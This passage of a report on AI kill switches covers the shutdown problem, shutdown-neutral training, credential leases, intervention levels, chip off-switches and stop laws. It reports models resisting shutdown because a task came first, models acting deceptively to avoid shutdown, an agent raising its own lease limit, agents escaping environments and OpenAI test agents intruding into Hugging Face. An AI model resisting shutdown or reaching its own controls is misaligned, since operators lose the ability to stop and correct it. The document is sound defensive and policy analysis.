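Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and find the same trade-off. They point out that deference is sometimes wrong, as when a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool offers the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which also allows for imperfect human judgement, concludes that a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

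The game suggests that a warning should include its reason. "Stop, because the bank details changed overnight" gives the agent more evidence than a bare order that the operator has information it lacks. But the argument works only for an agent that aims to benefit the human. An operator who suspects that an agent is pursuing something else cannot count on its uncertainty to make it accept the stop.

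### Thornley's theorems and a reply

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) is about how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The agent could have almost any goal. Thornley uses three theorems to show why this is difficult for agents whose preferences meet certain conditions, such as consistency. "Preference" here describes how an agent chooses and implies nothing about feelings.

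According to the First Theorem, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. This assumes that the agent gives up nothing by trying and has no objection to interfering with the button.

The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have a preference about the shutdown button. Thornley imagines an agent that finds facts and always prefers more of them. A short run and a long run could each yield zero to five facts, which gives 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. An agent that ranks every pair consistently can be indifferent in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one of the two runs and so has a reason to influence how long it operates.

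According to the Third Theorem, a patient agent will also accept a loss to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed. An agent that would rather find 101 facts in the next period than 50 now will also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown in the next period. Patience is part of what makes an agent useful, since most worthwhile projects require some early sacrifice. This theorem bears most directly on warnings, because a grace period gives the agent time to influence a later shutdown.

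Thornley doubts that training agents not to interfere with the button would be enough, since the training might cover only the kinds of interference developers thought of, or produce an aversion too weak to stop the agents when a lot is at stake.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that the First Theorem leaves out the shutdown request. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, a person's request to stop is evidence that continuing may do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would distinguish between continuing when no one has asked it to stop and continuing after someone has. Thorstad also cites work at Google DeepMind in which giving clearer instructions, or explaining the reason for the shutdown, eliminated resistance in three leading models.

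Thorstad's reply is persuasive about broadly well-meaning agents, and the high compliance rates in *ShutdownMod* fit it. It answers the claim that such agents would resist shutdown even when carrying on would cause a catastrophe. An operator's more ordinary problem is that even a small percentage of refusals is a lot when thousands of instances are running, and it isn't obvious beforehand which ones will refuse. The forced end after the grace period is for those cases.

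### Indifferent agents and written rules

Thornley has also proposed training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four in a short run, but it would have no preference between a short run and a long one. It could safely receive a warning, since it would have no reason to use the grace period to keep itself running.

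Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that trained agents in this way. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins and could press a button to delay their shutdown. The researchers scored each agent's neutrality as

−Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*),

where Pr(*l*) is the probability that the agent's run has length *l*. With two possible lengths, the score is highest when the agent ends up with each half of the time. The agents learned to be nearly neutral while collecting almost as many coins as possible for the length of each run.

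Thorstad objects that this measure doesn't show how much a neutral agent loses. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run yields ten. An ordinary agent would always delay its shutdown and collect ten, while a neutral agent would average 5.5, yet both would get the top score for usefulness. The loss grows with the value of the longer run. It may matter little for an agent like the invoice agent, whose operator decides how long it runs, but it would be serious for an agent that has to keep itself working on a long project. The agents were also tested in small grids, which are very different from an office.

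A developer could also give its models a written rule to accept shutdown even if a task fails as a result. This would address one of the most common reasons models gave for carrying on in *ShutdownMod*, that the task came first. But the developer would have to train the models to follow the rule, so Thornley's doubts about training apply here too. Developers therefore also need to test for resistance to shutdown. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft assesses its most advanced models for risks including "loss of control", in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

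### Whom to warn, and when

The runtime should almost always have a grace period. Whether to warn the users and the model depends on why the operator is stopping the agent.

| Recipient | Planned stop | Suspected mistake | Suspected attack or resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who rely on the agent | Days or hours ahead | As the stop begins, with an alternative | After the stop, unless someone's safety depends on the agent |
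| Runtime | Long enough to finish the current step and save | The same, with risky actions blocked at once | None if an attacker may control it; another program saves what it can |
| Model | In advance, with the reason | Once the runtime has blocked risky actions | Not before the stop |

In the invoice example, where the cause is still unknown, the operator should block new payments without telling the model and give the runtime 55 seconds to find out what happened to the twenty-third payment. If nothing suggests that an attacker controls the agent, the model can then receive a signed message saying that the finance department has cancelled the job and asking for a handover note. By then the agent should have only the tool for writing the note. If the note hasn't arrived when the time runs out, the process ends anyway.

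## Delivering the stop command, and what happens when the signal is lost

A stop command may fail to reach the machine because a truck is in a tunnel when the dispatcher presses the button, or because an agent's server has lost its network connection. The designer has to decide in advance what the machine does when it receives no signal. It can keep running until it receives a stop command, or it can stop unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue. Engineers call the second design a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to hold down to keep the train moving.

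If a truck stops only when it receives a command, a hijacked truck will keep driving if the link is down when the command is sent. Making trucks stop whenever they lose the signal prevents this, but it also stops trucks that lose the signal during normal driving.

### What the truck vendors chose

Six of the products in the Oak Ridge survey could disable or shut down a truck that had lost its signal, but FMCSA's study found that customers never used the feature. Instead, vendors with this capability notified a dispatcher, who then sought a decision. The vendors at the test track had the technology to shut a truck down automatically when it lost its signal, but none offered this as standard. They thought it unsafe because tall buildings block signals and some areas have few cell towers. A truck that shut down whenever it lost contact would eventually do so in city traffic without good reason.

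MAGTEC had an optional timer, off by default, which a carrier could set from 1 to 120 minutes. A truck that lost its signal ran normally until the time was up, and then the device acted. At 60 mph, the truck would travel between 1 and 120 miles in that time, depending on the setting. It would then stop somewhere without reception, where a remote release might not reach it.

The vendors' systems reacted much faster to a cut cable than to a lost signal. MAGTEC and BSM Wireless both showed that cutting a communication or antenna wire on a stationary truck shut off its engine at once. This is sensible because trucks lose reception every day, but their cables are rarely cut by accident. Some vendors also made lost contact less common. Wireless Matrix's equipment could switch between cellular and satellite networks, so it could stay in contact when one was unavailable.

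Even a working link can deliver an order late. One of the key practices in FMCSA's study is to give security messages priority over other traffic on a truck's wireless system, so that a shutdown order does not wait behind routine messages. An agent that takes its instructions from a queue has the same problem. If it handles ten messages a minute and 200 are waiting, it will take twenty minutes to reach a stop command sent as an ordinary message. The stop command needs its own route to the runtime, and the runtime has to check that route during tool calls as well as between them.

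### Leases for agents

For an AI agent, the dead man's switch is a *lease*, a permission that expires unless renewed. The operator gives the runtime a payment credential that works for, say, ten minutes. Before it expires, the runtime requests another from a renewal service, which issues one only after checking that nobody has ordered a stop. If someone has, or if the request never gets through, the old credential expires without a replacement and the supplier's portal refuses the next payment.

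MAGTEC's system for trucks had a similar feature. A dispatcher could issue a one-time maintenance code that let a mechanic use a truck for up to 99 hours. If a thief took the truck during that period, it would begin to shut down when the time ran out, without needing another message.

Existing products already supply part of what a lease needs. CrowdStrike (2026) advertises short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials for agents, and a separate CrowdStrike announcement describes granting access when an agent needs it and revoking it when the need ends. But a short lifetime is not enough to make a credential a lease, because many programs hold a second, long-lived credential whose only purpose is to fetch new short-lived ones, and they would keep fetching them after the operator issued a stop order. Renewal has to depend on something that the stop order changes.

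The portal, or a gateway in front of it, should check the lease's expiry time using its own clock. If the runtime does the check, a fault in the runtime can let the agent keep working after the lease expires.

An operator can also set permissions to expire after different lengths of time. The invoice agent's permission to pay might last one minute and its permission to read the portal an hour. When contact fails, the agent soon stops paying but can still find out what happened to the twenty-third payment.

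The runtime should treat a refusal from the renewal service differently from no answer, much as the truck vendors treated cut cables and weak signals differently. A refusal means that someone has ordered a stop, so the runtime should apply a restart lock. No answer probably means a network fault, so the agent can pause and resume after the next successful renewal, provided it first checks any action that was in progress.

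Stopping can also be the default when a person is unsure whether an alert is real. Axios reports that when OpenAI's monitoring flags an agent, responders are expected to pause its activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. As described, though, a person still has to carry out the pause, so the rule does not cover a responder who never sees the alert. OpenAI says it is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

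### How long a lease should last

Suppose the link fails just after a renewal, and the operator orders a stop a moment later. The agent can work until the lease ends and may start one last action just before then. The worst-case run-on time is therefore

lease length + longest action in progress.

With a ten-minute lease and a portal that takes 45 seconds to confirm a payment, the total is 10 minutes 45 seconds. The processing time can be longer than the lease. If the agent uploads a file of 500 payments that the bank takes an hour to process, payments can continue for 61 minutes even with a one-minute lease.

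A ten-minute lease would not stop any of the invoice agent's remaining seventeen payments, because at one payment every ten seconds the agent would finish them in under three minutes. A one-minute lease would stop about eleven.

Short leases cause false stops. In a hypothetical example, an agent's link fails three times a day, for two minutes on average, and outage lengths follow an exponential distribution, so longer outages are rarer. The chance that an outage lasts longer than *L* minutes is then e^(−*L*/2). An agent that stops after *L* minutes without contact would make an average of 3e^(−*L*/2) false stops a day.

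| Limit | False stops (invented figures) | Payments possible within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.8 a day | 6 |
| 2 minutes | 1.1 a day | 12 |
| 5 minutes | 0.25 a day, or one every four days | 30 |
| 10 minutes | 0.02 a day, or one every seven weeks | 60 |

The table assumes that the runtime renews the lease almost continuously, so the full limit remains when an outage begins. If the runtime renews a ten-minute lease only every five minutes, an outage may begin with little more than five minutes left. The average then rises to 0.09 false stops a day, more than four times the figure in the table. Renewing every minute lowers the average to about 0.03 but adds some network traffic.

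Given the cost of each kind of failure, an operator can calculate the best limit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a false stop costs $400 in staff time. Once in 200 days, on average, the operator needs to stop the agent during an outage, and the agent then does $1,000 of harm a minute for the whole lease. The expected daily cost in dollars is

1,200e^(−*L*/2) + 5*L*,

which is lowest when *L* is about 9.6 minutes. If the agent could do $50,000 of harm a minute, the best limit would be about 1.8 minutes. The limit changes slowly because the number of false stops climbs so steeply as leases get shorter. Each doubling of the potential harm takes only 1.4 minutes off the best lease.

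The exponential distribution is the weak point in this calculation, because real networks sometimes fail for hours, for instance when a digger cuts a cable. A lease long enough to outlast such an outage would be too long to be useful. A long outage also stops every agent on the link at once, which could overwhelm the staff who have to take over, as the San Francisco power cut overwhelmed Waymo's.

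A lease can expire after a set amount of work as well as after a set time. A lease that permits five payments limits the loss to those five, however fast the agent works and however long the outage lasts. For an agent that moves money, it seems best to set both limits and end the lease at whichever comes first.

Leases are a backup for the stop command. While the link works, the command takes effect within seconds, and the lease matters only when the command fails to arrive.

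### Where a stop can act

An agent depends on networks, chips and power as well as its model, runtime, tools and credentials, and an operator can intervene at each of them. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, calls these points *intervention levels*. They range from the hardware and buildings that an AI system runs on to the software and communications it acts through. Each level has one or more *intervention owners*, who have the technical control to carry out a stop and may be neither the AI's developer nor its owner. Each level also allows both narrow and broad actions. At the infrastructure level, for example, an intervention owner might disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

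The next table applies this scheme to an agent like the one paying invoices.

| Place | Who usually controls it | Narrow stop | Broad stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | The deploying company's gateway staff, or the model's provider | Block one agent's requests | Suspend the company's account | Tool calls already sent, and scripts that need no model |
| Runtime | The company that deploys the agent | Pause one instance | Shut down the server and every agent on it | Programs the agent started elsewhere |
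| Tool gateway | The deploying company, or the tool's provider | Refuse payments | Refuse every tool | Any route that bypasses the gateway |
| Credentials | Whoever issued them, such as the IT department or a bank | Revoke the payment key | Disable the agent's whole identity | Open sessions, until the service checks again |
| Network | The company's network staff, or a cloud or internet provider | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses | Work inside the machine |
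| Chips | The data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect all the chips running a model | Orders already waiting in other systems |
| Power | The data-centre operator | Unplug one server | Cut the main and backup supplies | Orders already waiting in other systems |

In the case of the changed bank details, the tool gateway is the best place to intervene, because it can block payments while the agent continues to read records. But a finance department that rents its agent from a software company may control neither the gateway nor the runtime, only the credentials it issued. The department should find out which of these it controls before the agent makes its first payment.

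Other incidents require intervention at other levels. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that a provider could block a malicious customer of a commercial model by filtering internet addresses, restricting access to the model, blocking the *harness* (which this report calls the runtime) or disconnecting chips. An agent that has escaped its environment without its deployer's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, by organisations that have to coordinate. Whoever orders the stop has to identify where the incident originates and the least disruptive intervention that would end it. They also have to work out who owns that intervention, how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. The law determines whether the owner has to obey.

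Power is the crudest level and the easiest to verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a data centre's power draw can show whether its chips are running, though an inspector also has to know about backup generators. Unplugging a whole building would also cut off any unrelated computing inside, such as a hospital's records system, so the paper advises against housing important non-AI computing with AI chips. Operators could instead unplug particular servers and prove it with cameras.

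### Keeping the stop out of the agent's reach

A hijacker who found the device in the engine compartment could try to disconnect it, so vendors hid their equipment or made it react to tampering. An AI agent may have easier access to its own controls. Ma and Forzani (2026) write in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that an agent needs broad privileges to be useful, but those privileges also let it reach any enforcement that runs in software on the same computer. They cite reports of leading models that behaved deceptively or tried to avoid being shut down.

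However, the agent needs no such motive. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why a nightly job keeps failing and fix it. The job fails because its lease expires after ten minutes, and the agent can edit the file that sets the lease. Raising the lease from 10 minutes to 1,000 would be a competent repair, and a human engineer in a hurry might do the same.

Operators can protect the control by putting it where the agent has no permission to make changes. An agent that can rewrite anything on its own server still cannot change the expiry time that a bank's computer checks. It also cannot change a model provider's account controls unless it has the administrator's password. Protecting the control is harder when the agent manages a company's cloud systems, because its ordinary work may include changing networks and issuing credentials. The renewal service for such an agent should run in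 a separate account with different administrators.

A stop control further from the agent has less information about what the agent is doing. The runtime can detect that the twenty-third payment is half-finished, while the people who control the chips can see only that the machine is busy. It therefore makes sense to use the runtime for careful stops and to keep a blunter control further away, for when the runtime fails or the agent has changed it.

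### What MuleSoft and CrowdStrike cut off

MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch works mainly by cutting off an agent's access to models. MuleSoft says that on most platforms an operator can stop one agent only by shutting down the runtime it shares with healthy ones. Its product blocks the chosen agent at every *model proxy*, a checkpoint that passes requests to the models, so the agent cannot switch to another proxy. Neighbouring agents also refuse its requests. Axios adds that the switch blocks the credentials the agent needs. The product records who made each intervention, when, and what it targeted, and any later change to the record is detectable.

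A Restore command returns the agent to the state it was in before the freeze, so MuleSoft says a mistaken stop loses only seconds. This is an advantage, because people hesitate to press a button whose effects they cannot undo. The claim is more accurate for an agent that answers questions than for one that pays invoices, since someone would still have to check the twenty-third payment. MuleSoft sensibly advises customers to practise a stop and a restore on an agent that is not in production.

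Descriptions of CrowdStrike's switch differ slightly. EconoTimes reported at launch that it blocks an agent's access to models through CrowdStrike's own gateway or a connected one from another company. The ability to end the agent's process on the computer where it runs was to follow "soon", with no date given. The launch post from CrowdStrike (2026) likewise describes control over model access and a foundation for wider containment. But according to CrowdStrike's page of new releases, the switch already "terminates malicious agents in real time" through the Falcon sensor, the company's security software on customers' machines. That page also carries a warning that it may discuss unreleased features. Because no single way of stopping an agent appears in every account, a customer should test both the gateway block and process termination before relying on either.

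If the invoice agent has written a short script that submits the remaining payments one after another, blocking the model would leave the script running. Ending the agent's process might stop the script, if it runs as part of that process. Neither step would recall a payment already sent. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who calls such a switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". Kaushik adds that its value depends on how quickly someone detects the problem, which systems it covers and whether an attacker has compromised the security software too.

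### Off-switches in chips

Chips are harder for an agent to reach than any gateway. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would need a valid licence to run. According to Axios, the think tank said versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design in which each chip would contain thousands of small *security blocks*, each performing a simple but essential task, such as routing data. A block works only while it has a positive *usage allowance*. To top this up, it generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, which returns a licence signed for that number, so the licence can't be reused. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block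 stops doing its task, and the chip's results become useless. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, which acts as a restart lock.

This works like a lease that expires after a set amount of work. Petrie chose a dead man's switch because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place that someone has shielded and disconnected from the internet. The design uses many blocks to defeat physical tampering, since a thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. The blocks would take up little room, since 10,000 of them at 40,000 transistors each come to 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

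*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this with a design that puts enforcement in a single *guarantee processor*, inside a tamper-proof enclosure between the chip and the outside world. One processor is easier to protect physically, but it is a single point of failure.

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time for repairing a broken network or even carrying licences to the data centre on a storage device. That is reasonable for the main purpose of making large numbers of stolen or diverted chips useless, but it is far too slow for stopping an agent in the middle of an incident. With three days left on the licence, an agent making six payments a minute could make nearly 26,000 more. A lapsed licence would also halt everything else on the chip, which may be serving many customers. If a power cut also took down the network, the chips would restart with no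 allowance and no way to request one.

Ma and Forzani propose a faster and gentler control, which slows a chip by restricting its memory system. In their simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting one dimension of a shared cache to an eighth slowed the reading of a prompt by 80% but barely affected the writing of an answer. Making the same cache eight times slower to respond slowed the writing but barely affected the reading, so an operator who wanted to slow both would need both controls. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a millisecond. Software could not read or change the setting, and only a cryptographically verified order from a trusted authority, or a detector on the chip itself, could trigger it. This would slow a chip much as depowering slows a vehicle, and it has the same limitation as any rate limit.

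These designs remain proposals and simulations. Petrie's blocks would have to be designed into the circuit, so only future chips could include them. Stopping agents on existing chips would still depend on gateways, credentials and the power switch.

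## Who may order a stop

Police could not stop a truck by themselves with the systems that FMCSA studied in 2007. They had to ask the carrier or the vendor's control centre to send the command. The researchers came to see this as an advantage, because the officers and companies they consulted strongly agreed that police should act only together with a dispatcher.

### Carriers, control centres and the police

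The large carrier that stopped its hijacked truck had bought 450 of the devices and kept the decision to use them inside the company. Its system administrators, who had taken a four-hour course, were responsible for starting any shutdown. Swain Oil Transport, a San Diego fuel haulier with nine tankers, could not send the shutdown command itself and relied on its vendor, Satellite Security Systems. The vendor's centre would track the truck, call the police and cut the engine once officers had surrounded the truck and given the order. But if the system blocked a truck because it did not recognise the driver, the centre released the truck only after an authorised person at Swain called.

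Officers told the researchers that stopping a truck would be impractical without help from someone who had the necessary information and controls. Because the vendors kept the equipment, police forces also did not have to replace it as the technology changed.

The people consulted thought that carriers could block a parked truck's next start without the police. They thought carriers could also stop a moving truck themselves if the equipment did so safely and there was no security concern about the driver or the cargo. Some disputes over trucks are civil matters, so police would need a way to verify that a crime had occurred before they took part. Nobody had yet worked out how long the legal steps might delay an order.

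### The police procedure

FMCSA's study proposes a procedure for Tennessee's state police when a truck is moving. The police dispatcher verifies the details of the company, truck and driver, and the police then assess the threat. An ordinary stolen truck is a low threat, since its main danger is its size and weight. Officers should try a normal traffic stop, let the truck go if the driver refuses, and encourage the owner not to intervene, since that could create a larger risk. A stolen gasoline truck is a moderate threat. Officers again try a traffic stop first, but if the driver refuses, a supervisor decides whether to shut the truck down. The threat is high if police believe terrorists control an extremely dangerous cargo. Even then, officers look for the safest place to stop the truck, unless it is near a likely target.

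The police dispatcher works through a checklist, condensed here.

| Item | What the dispatcher does |
|---|---|
| Company, truck, driver, cargo and position | Checks the credentials against official databases, and refers a failed check to a supervisor |
| Level of risk | Low: takes no action. Medium: proceeds if the threat is greater than the risk. High: proceeds |
| Whether the shutdown disables brakes and steering | If so, proceeds only at the high level |
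| Time to take effect, time to stop, and speed | Works out how far the truck will travel |
| Road ahead | Considers traffic and weather, and avoids hills, curves, tunnels, bridges and places without reception |
| All criteria met | Tells the owner that the shutdown can begin, and tells the patrol cars when it has |

The dispatcher estimates the distance by multiplying the total minutes by the speed in mph and dividing by 60. If the shutdown takes two minutes to take effect and two more to stop a truck traveling at 60 mph, the estimate is four miles. This is too high because it assumes that the truck stays at full speed the whole time. For the school bus without braking, the same method would give 0.82 miles instead of 0.51. Overestimating is safer than underestimating because it makes the dispatcher look for a longer stretch of clear road.

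At least two patrol cars, and preferably three, follow the truck. An officer in the first car keeps the truck in sight and judges when the road is suitable. The second car is there to control traffic, and the third to help with arrests. When the officer reports good conditions, the dispatcher confirms the checklist and tells the owner. The owner sends the command after deciding that the technical requirements are met and that the shutdown should go ahead. Normally, the officer, the dispatcher and the owner can each prevent the shutdown. A higher authority can order an immediate shutdown if waiting would be worse than the worst outcome of stopping the truck.

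The procedure depends on police reaching the truck. In remote parts of Oregon, that could take an hour and a half. The study's fallback is to have the truck report its position more often, which helps choose a place to stop it but doesn't show who else is on the road.

Current products such as Verizon Connect's starter block and MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch log who ordered a stop. The police checklist improves on a log because the dispatcher has to find the answers before the stop. A similar short form for AI agents could list the agent, the person requesting the stop, what depends on the agent, and how many more actions it could complete before the stop takes effect. In an emergency, the operator could block the agent's irreversible actions first and fill in the form afterwards.

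### Who can see an agent, and who can stop it

With trucks, the officer could see the road and the owner could stop the engine. These abilities are also divided for AI agents, but among more parties.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can usually stop |
|---|---|---|
| User, such as a finance clerk | The task and its results, including a wrong bank account | Their own session or task |
| Deploying company | Its agents' tool calls, and what depends on them | Its own instances, tools and credentials |
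| Developer that hosts the model | Use of the model by many customers, and its own test results | The model's answers, for one customer or for all |
| Cloud provider | Servers, network traffic and power use, but seldom the purpose of the work | Servers and connections |
| Government | What companies report, and its own intelligence | Whatever the law allows it to order others to stop |

The clerk in the invoice example is like the officer behind the truck. The clerk knows last month's bank details for the suppliers, and the developer and the cloud provider probably don't. But if the same model were misdirecting payments at fifty companies, each clerk would see one odd incident, while the developer might see a pattern.

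Perez points out that companies deploying AI are in a weaker position than airlines. An airline does not build its aircraft, but it can use its own engineers and flight data to challenge the manufacturer. A bank or hospital often notices a problem with an AI system before the developer does, yet it cannot inspect the model and has to rely on the developer's account.

The target of an agent's actions may also be able to stop them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team and the company's own agents detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own test four days later. Hugging Face didn't need permission to defend its systems, but it could only end the agents' access to them, and stopping the agents themselves was up to OpenAI.

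### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that "kill switch" makes stopping sound like an engineering problem, when much of the difficulty lies in deciding who may do it and why. His framework divides the problem into four questions:

- What can be stopped, at which point, how quickly and with what side effects? (*technical affordances*)
- Who may stop it, under what conditions and against whose objection? (*interruption authority*)
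- What evidence is enough to justify a stop? (*epistemic triggers*)
- Whose knowledge counts in making or disputing the decision? (*epistemic standing*)

The Tennessee procedure answers all four questions for a truck. The equipment can slow the engine, the owner may send the command, the threat level and the checklist provide the evidence, and the officer who can see the road knows best when to send it. A company that has bought a stop button for its agents has answered only the first question. It also needs to decide in advance whether a finance clerk who notices the changed bank details at six in the evening may press the button without asking a manager.

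Even when it is clear who may order a stop, people may not act. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button beside him. Perez recounts that riders passed for more than twenty minutes, and a few tried to help, before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. An organisation that wants its staff to stop an agent should therefore do more than give them permission. It could let them practise, and promise not to punish stops made in good faith that turn out to be unnecessary.

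### Who stopped harmful AI systems

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He set aside 80 to develop the method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved disagreements by rules he had set in advance and decided the hard cases himself.

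After he removed 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, 1,213 remained. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, or 80%. The 241 stops came from these sources:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
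| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

The 80% figure should be read with care because the database collects things that went wrong. If someone stops an agent before it does any harm, there may be nothing to report. The figure also depends on what counts as a stop. Perez did not count a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a child, because the harm was already over. But he did count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car had killed a pedestrian. The distinction between these cases is not clear-cut.

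In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. There were 241 actual stops, so people or systems with a stop available used it only about two-fifths of the time. In the other 632 incidents, a stop was possible in principle but nobody was in a position to carry it out. Perez judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126.

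The share of cases attributed to missing authority is large partly because Perez included deepfakes and similar material spread through online platforms, though he accepts that no technology can reliably screen such material in advance. Someone who gave that limit more weight would classify many of these cases as technical. The two models also agreed less often about whether a stop was feasible (60% of incidents) than about what had stopped the system (80%). When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, he changed five.

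The result reverses for physical harm. Technology was the missing element in 51 of 64 such cases, and in 30 of 35 cases involving systems that acted with little supervision. Most of those 30 systems were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents. Six cases are too few to show whether a company's invoice agent is more likely to lack a working control or a person with the authority to use it.

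Systems that acted with little supervision were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for simpler tools. That may be because people watch autonomous machines more closely or because those machines are more dangerous, but Perez's data are not enough to tell which.

### What the law provides

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that seven contain binding requirements on stopping. The proportion means little, because the forty include thirteen similar American state laws on companion chatbots and about a dozen voluntary documents. Only three of the seven, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system while it is running. None of the seven covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips or the power supply.

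Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system's provider must build in this ability, and the company using the system must assign the overseers. Under Article 26(5), that company must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. An agent that only pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk.

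No public official may press the stop button that Article 14 requires. The powers officials do have are better suited to dealing with a defective product than with an agent that is emptying a bank account. National authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and a recall can include disabling its use. But they act after evaluating the system and can give the company up to fifteen working days to comply. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

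Under South Korea's law, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because no agency has the lead and no institution exists to carry it out. In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system in response to a serious incident, and government agencies can also order a suspension.

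The United States has no AI law that lets an official halt a running system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports give the officials who receive them no power to act. California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model and of the derivatives they controlled, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

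### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would create a federal power to order a stop. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as an amendment to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The bill went to the subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection and was still in committee in late November.

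The House bill would cover developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). These developers would have to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, end access to it, suspend an identified pattern of use, and shut it down. They would also have to report incidents.

Under the bill described in Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would hold the power to order a slowdown or shutdown, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The secretary could use it only after a "covered incident". TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) gives as examples a loss of control over the system and unintended conduct that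 causes harm above a set level.

This trigger is narrower than the one in the Tennessee procedure. Police there could act on the danger a truck posed before it had hurt anyone, while Perez reads the bill as a response to an incident that has already happened rather than to imminent harm. If a developer's tests showed that a model was about to escape its controls, the secretary might have to wait. But the narrower trigger also makes it harder for an official to shut down a system on suspicion alone.

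A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to decide. The company could then go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would stay in force while the secretary reconsidered it. Stopping a system before hearing the company's objections is reasonable if a mistaken stop causes only a delay, but five days is long for a hospital or utility that depends on the system. The secretary would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capabilities, and could require companies to prepare to switch to a backup system or an earlier version.

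The order would go to the company that operates the AI system. The secretary could not use it to make a cloud provider disconnect servers or a gateway block an agent's requests. If the company had lost control of its agents, it might be unable to carry out the order.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government had brought about a shutdown six weeks before the bill appeared, using a law written for another purpose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic gave Mythos, with some of the safeguards lifted, only to selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

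On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic had no way to separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. It did not publish the order. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It still trained a new filter that blocked the method, and the government validated the fix. The company restored access in stages and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. In the same period, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest at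 the government's request.

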